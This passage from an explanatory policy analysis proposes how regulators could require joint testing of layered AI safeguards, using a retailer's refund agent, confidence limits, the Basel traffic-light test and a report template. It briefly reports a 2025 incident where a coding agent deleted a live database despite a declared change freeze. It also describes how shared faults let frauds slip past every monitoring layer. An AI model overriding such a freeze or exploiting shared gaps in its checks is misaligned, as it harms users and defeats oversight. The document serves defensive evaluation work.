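Suppose that n frauds produce no joint misses. If the true joint miss rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 / n

To show that its joint miss rate is below 0.1%, the retailer therefore needs about 3,000 frauds with no joint misses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the number as 2,995.

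The required number of tests rises quickly once failures appear. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number needed to show, with 90% confidence, that an AI policy controlling a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. The last column applies the same method to the retailer's stricter target.

| Failures found | Cases needed to show a rate below 5%, with 90% confidence | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
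|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 77 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 105 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 132 | about 7,750 |

A bad stack can easily pass smaller tests. Kaur calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of getting through 520 cases, the size of one widely used set of harmful prompts, without a failure, and a 12% chance of getting through 2,100.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the retailer's 3,000 frauds are 120 tricks with 25 variations each, and the results within each trick have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, so the test is equivalent to about 880 independent cases. The upper limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur adds that when an expert adapts each message to the previous reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

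Small tests also cannot reliably rule out correlation. Suppose two layers each miss 2% of frauds and fail together five times as often as independence predicts, which gives a joint miss rate of 0.2%. A test of 1,000 frauds would find no joint misses 14% of the time. Independent layers would produce the same result 67% of the time, so a deployer that reports "no correlation found" after such a test has little evidence that its layers fail independently.

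Deployers should not choose a standard for independence after they have seen the results. Even Yang, who set one in advance, already knew some results from an earlier set of verdicts, so it would be better for the regulator to set the standard.

#### Rare catastrophes

Counting misses does not work for catastrophes that a stack should almost never allow. A stack that misses one catastrophic command in 100,000 would pass a test of 100,000 such commands without a miss 37% of the time. It would take about three billion runs without a failure to show by sampling alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

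Deployers therefore need other evidence for these harms. If a mathematical proof covers all but 1% of the cases that will arise, the number of test runs needed falls from three billion to about 30 million. The retailer could more simply remove the agent's permission to delete customer records, and would then only have to check that the permission is gone.

Skilled attackers can also provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign doesn't break the system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful result to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and a deployer would have to measure its own testers'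 success rates. The retailer could build a copy of its stack with a known hole and count how many independent teams find it.

When the harm is rare, one successful attack is more informative than a test that finds no failures. If testers can reproduce an attack that deletes the customer database, the retailer knows that its safeguards can fail this way, regardless of the average failure rate.

### A three-level scheme

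The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator allows a joint miss rate of at most 0.5% for refund fraud and requires a test with 3,000 independent frauds. A stack exactly at the limit would miss 15 on average.

| Level | Joint misses | Other triggers | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | 0 to 8 | None | Keep every verdict and show the records to the regulator on request |
| 2. Report and repair | 9 to 22 | One fault disables two layers, even if nobody is harmed; the deployer leaves a layer out of the test | Report the result, repair the stack and retest it by a deadline |
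| 3. Restrict or stop | 23 or more | Testers reproduce a joint miss that would cause irreversible harm; a second level 2 result follows a repair | Restrict or stop the affected actions at once, until the stack passes a retest |

With 8 joint misses or fewer, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. With 23 or more, the regulator can be 95% confident that it is above the limit. A result between 9 and 22 supports neither conclusion, and under the scheme the deployer bears the burden of that uncertainty.

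A stack with a true rate of 0.3%, well within the limit, would still be placed in level 2 about 54% of the time. The retailer can reduce this risk by testing more frauds, but it has to choose the number in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding cases and stop as soon as the result looked good.

### The traffic-light test for bank models

Bank supervisors already use a graded test of this type. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of an international standard, covers banks that use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank counts how many times its losses exceed the estimate over 250 trading days, and the total determines the supervisor's response.

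| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | None |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | More capital, rising with each exception |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | The highest multiplier, or a ban on using the model |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why the standard has three zones instead of a single pass mark. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject an accurate model 10.8% of the time and accept a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should 43.9% of the time. If they rejected only models with ten or more exceptions, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept the bad model 97% of the time.

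The guidance also explains how to adapt the zones to other sample sizes. Amber begins at the first number for which an accurate model would produce that many exceptions or fewer at least 95% of the time. Red begins at the first number for which this would happen at least 99.99% of the time. For the retailer's 3,000 frauds and 0.5% limit, green would run from 0 to 21 joint misses, amber from 22 to 30, and red from 31 upwards.

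These zones are much more lenient than the illustrative scheme because a model is presumed accurate until its exceptions suggest otherwise. A stack with a true joint miss rate of 0.7% would be in the green zone about 56% of the time. The presumption is easier to defend for a bank, whose supervisor has approved the model and receives a new result every trading day. An AI deployer can run thousands of extra cases overnight, so it is reasonable to require proof that its stack is good enough.

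Some of the Basel rules would transfer well. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so the retailer would treat a missing verdict as a miss. Banks must explain every exception. Trading desks also face a test of how closely the model tracks their profits and losses. A desk that fails this test badly cannot use the model again until the desk reaches the test's green zone and has met the exception limits for the past 12 months.

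The main difference is that a bank's exceptions come from market movements it did not choose, while somebody has to write or select the retailer's fraud cases. The regulator would therefore need to supervise the choice of cases as well as the count.

### Lessons from AI incident reporting

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents should come to the attention of authorities in other countries. The criteria include whether AI caused the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it could spread across borders and whether the incident was a near miss. The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and found that five called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response.

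The study found four common flaws in the design of reporting rules, and each has a counterpart in joint testing.

| Flaw | Counterpart in the retailer's stack | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule waits for confirmed harm | Two layers stop reading attachments, but no fraudster notices | Make the shared fault itself a trigger |
| The rule considers each incident alone | The same faulty tool causes one small loss a month | Group failures that have the same cause |
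| Nobody can test whether an event meets the legal definition | The rule requires a report of any "serious loss of independence" | Use counts that the deployer can produce |
| The rule assumes a single event with a beginning and an end | A few frauds get past every layer each day | Set a normal range and report unusual rises |

One of the two alerts shows the value of reporting near misses. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was low, but an attacker could have done far more damage.

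Gomez and colleagues took the idea of grouping from the EU's rules on financial firms' computer systems, which require firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. Their evidence for it is mixed. They report that grouping let two of the incidents, one involving sexualised deepfakes and the other psychological harm to chatbot users, pass a severity test set at level 4 of 5, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical definitions. Ten incidents are also too few to show how often the criteria would fail. The four flaws are still good reasons to be wary of a scheme that relies on one count from one test.

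### What a report should contain

A regulator cannot interpret "no joint failures found" without knowing how many cases the deployer tried and what it counted as a failure. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about the safety of leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

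The table shows what the retailer might report.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Counts and denominators | 12 joint misses in 3,000 independent frauds; 41 false alarms in 2,000 honest refunds; results for each layer and each type of fraud |
| Definition of a miss | The stack pays the refund; for escalated cases, the reviewer's decision counts |
| Versions | The model that answered each call, plus prompts, rules, thresholds and the order of the layers |
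| Conditions | Normal load for all 3,000 frauds; a separate run of 1,000 with the review queue full |
| Attacks | Two classes of attack, 80 hours of work, full knowledge of the layers |
| Shared components | The classifier and judge use one attachment tool; the judge's vendor would not disclose its base model |
| Untested layers | The payment company's own fraud filter |
| Response | Cause of each joint miss, repair, person responsible and date of retest |

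The entry on untested layers prevents a deployer from implying that the test covered everything. It also shows the regulator where the real joint miss rate might differ from the measured one. In this example, the payment company's filter might stop some of the 12 frauds, but the retailer should not claim that benefit until it has tested the filter.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, recommends a similar record for AI systems in finance. It also recommends giving each system a status, such as approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended or retired. AIUC sells insurance and assurance for AI, so it would profit from stricter documentation, but a visible status would help staff know whether they may use a system.

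### Publishing results without helping attackers

Publication would let customers compare deployers and let researchers check the tests. It could also show fraudsters which layers share a weakness. A full report on the retailer's stack might include the forged receipts that worked, the tool that failed to read them and the expected repair date.

Yang's study sets a partial example. The public files contain every layer's verdict on all 1,119 actions and records of which model answered. They omit the text of the external test cases and the prompts because the dangerous actions are written as attacks. Other researchers can request the missing material. Without it, they can recalculate most of the statistics, but not the results that depend on the text, such as the effect of the extra rules.

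Publishing even a table of verdicts for a live stack would be risky, since it would show attackers which layers to target. The retailer could instead publish its joint miss rate for each broad type of harm, the size and date of the test, and its current status. It would give the individual verdicts and successful attacks to the regulator in confidence. AIUC likewise recommends giving boards, supervisors and technical staff different levels of detail from the same evidence.

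Secrecy puts other companies that use the same products at risk, because a trick that gets past the retailer's classifier and judge may work against every customer of both vendors. The regulator should therefore warn the vendors and their other customers privately, and publish the details once they have had time to make repairs. The cases in future tests should stay secret even after publication.

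### The order of repairs

Suppose 12 joint misses have put the retailer in level 2. Truncated attachments caused 7 of them, forged courier receipts caused 4, and the last has no known cause. The retailer should normally start with the repair that burdens its honest customers least and use harsher measures only if necessary.

A repair should begin by removing the shared fault. A new attachment tool that reads whole files, or rejects files it cannot read, might eliminate 7 misses without adding a safeguard layer.

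The retailer could deal with the forged receipts by adding a different kind of layer, a program that compares each receipt with the courier's own records. Ghanem prefers fixed checks like this wherever they exist. The new layer will raise some false alarms, for instance when the courier's records are late.

If too many frauds still get through, the retailer can restrict the agent by lowering the maximum refund, requiring a person to approve refunds without a delivery record, or holding payments for a day so that staff can cancel them. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor in deciding how much freedom to give an AI system. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor then separated development data from live data, improved recovery and added a mode in which the agent could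 plan but not act, measures that work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

Suspension is the last resort because it also stops the agent's useful work. The retailer needs to practise it, and Ghanem recommends timing how long a halt takes. If fraudsters can steal £135,000 an hour, a halt that takes 20 minutes costs £45,000.

At Level 3, the order is initially reversed. If testers find a way to delete the customer database, the retailer should remove the agent's access immediately, then look for the shared cause.

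#### Retesting the whole stack

A repair can cause new misses, so the retailer cannot subtract the repaired ones and report that the number has fallen from 12 to 1. A new attachment tool may pass text to the judge in a different form, and a new layer may send the reviewers more cases than they can handle. The regulator should therefore require a retest of the whole stack after any repair that changes a layer or its input.

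AIUC generally favours targeted reassessment when a company can show that a change leaves the rest of the system unaffected. That is sensible for many risks, but the joint miss rate depends on every layer, so changing one can alter it even if the others stay the same. When all the layers judge the same input separately, the retailer can retest by running only the new layer and combining its verdicts with the stored verdicts of the others. It has to rerun every layer if one changes what another receives.

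The retest should repeat the frauds that got through before, to confirm that the repair works, and add a fresh set. Only the fresh set should count towards the joint miss rate, because the developers may have fitted the repair to the old cases.

### The case for a legal duty

The argument for making joint tests compulsory has four premises:

1. Separate tests of each layer cannot reveal how often the layers fail together.
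2. Deployers can measure joint failure well enough to guide decisions.
3. Many deployers will not measure it unless the law requires them to.
4. Regulators can act on the results.

Two layers' individual miss rates do not determine their joint miss rate, so testing each layer separately cannot establish it. Engineers may sometimes be able to establish independence by examining the design, as with a payment cap and a separate power supply, but nobody can list everything that two language models learned from similar text.

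Deployers can measure joint failure within limits. A few thousand cases are enough to detect a joint miss rate of 1%, and an attack on the assembled stack can reveal weaknesses that no list of past frauds contains. Neither method can establish that a catastrophe is a one-in-a-billion event. Deployers required to report such a number would be tempted to make it up, so for rare catastrophes the law should require limits on what the system can do.

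The evidence that deployers will not run these tests voluntarily is the weakest part of the argument. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers are usually the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it. Kaur's review suggests that even leading developers publish too little to support their safety claims. But both studies concern developers rather than deployers, and a company may run tests that it never publishes. The retailer also has a good reason to test, because it loses its own money when frauds get through.

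The incentive to test is weaker when someone else bears the harm. If an employer's checks all fail to notice that its AI system has wrongly rejected a qualified applicant, the applicant misses out on a job and the employer may never find out. The employer could even see testing as a danger, since a bad result would be evidence against it in court. The case for a legal duty is therefore much stronger for recruitment, credit and medicine than for refunds.

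Bank supervision shows that regulators can impose consequences that increase with the number of failures. An AI regulator would also need people who can choose realistic test cases and recognise a manipulated test. Without them, it could start by requiring deployers to keep records and report shared faults, and set numerical limits later.

#### Cost

Running the models is usually the cheap part of a joint test, though critics object that such tests are expensive. Yang's main run of three judges took 642 calls, which used about 26 million input tokens (the units of text that models process) and 1.3 million output tokens. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the calls would cost about $160. Yang analysed the results on a laptop.

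People cost far more. If an expert needs two minutes to check the correct answer for each of 3,000 cases, that alone takes 100 hours, and skilled attackers and human reviewers add to the cost. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt low-risk systems and to let companies with identical stacks share a test, but it is a weaker reason not to test a system that can deny thousands of people a loan.

#### False assurance

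A pass might also make people trust a stack too much. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a badly chosen test could certify compliance with a flawed measure instead of real safety. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users, and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. A clean result on one set of cases may therefore not apply to another, although the comparison does not show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks, because the users were mostly asking ordinary questions.

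The regulator can reduce the danger that people will read a test result as a general endorsement by refusing to certify any stack as "safe". Each result should state the upper limit on the joint miss rate, the types of attack and the test conditions. People may still misread it, as they do many certificates. But deployers already make claims about layered protection, often by multiplying miss rates, and a measured limit stated with its conditions is less misleading than those claims.

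#### Fast model change

Finally, a test result may be out of date within days. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. AIUC lists many changes that should prompt reassessment, including new models, prompts, tools, permissions and review procedures. If each one required a full retest, the retailer might delay security fixes.

The retailer could instead rerun its stored cases automatically after every change, and hire attackers only at fixed intervals or after a major change. If the vendor still offers the old version, the retailer could also keep it running until the new one passes. When a vendor replaces a model without notice, the agent should have only limited powers, such as paying small refunds that staff can reverse, until the stack passes again.
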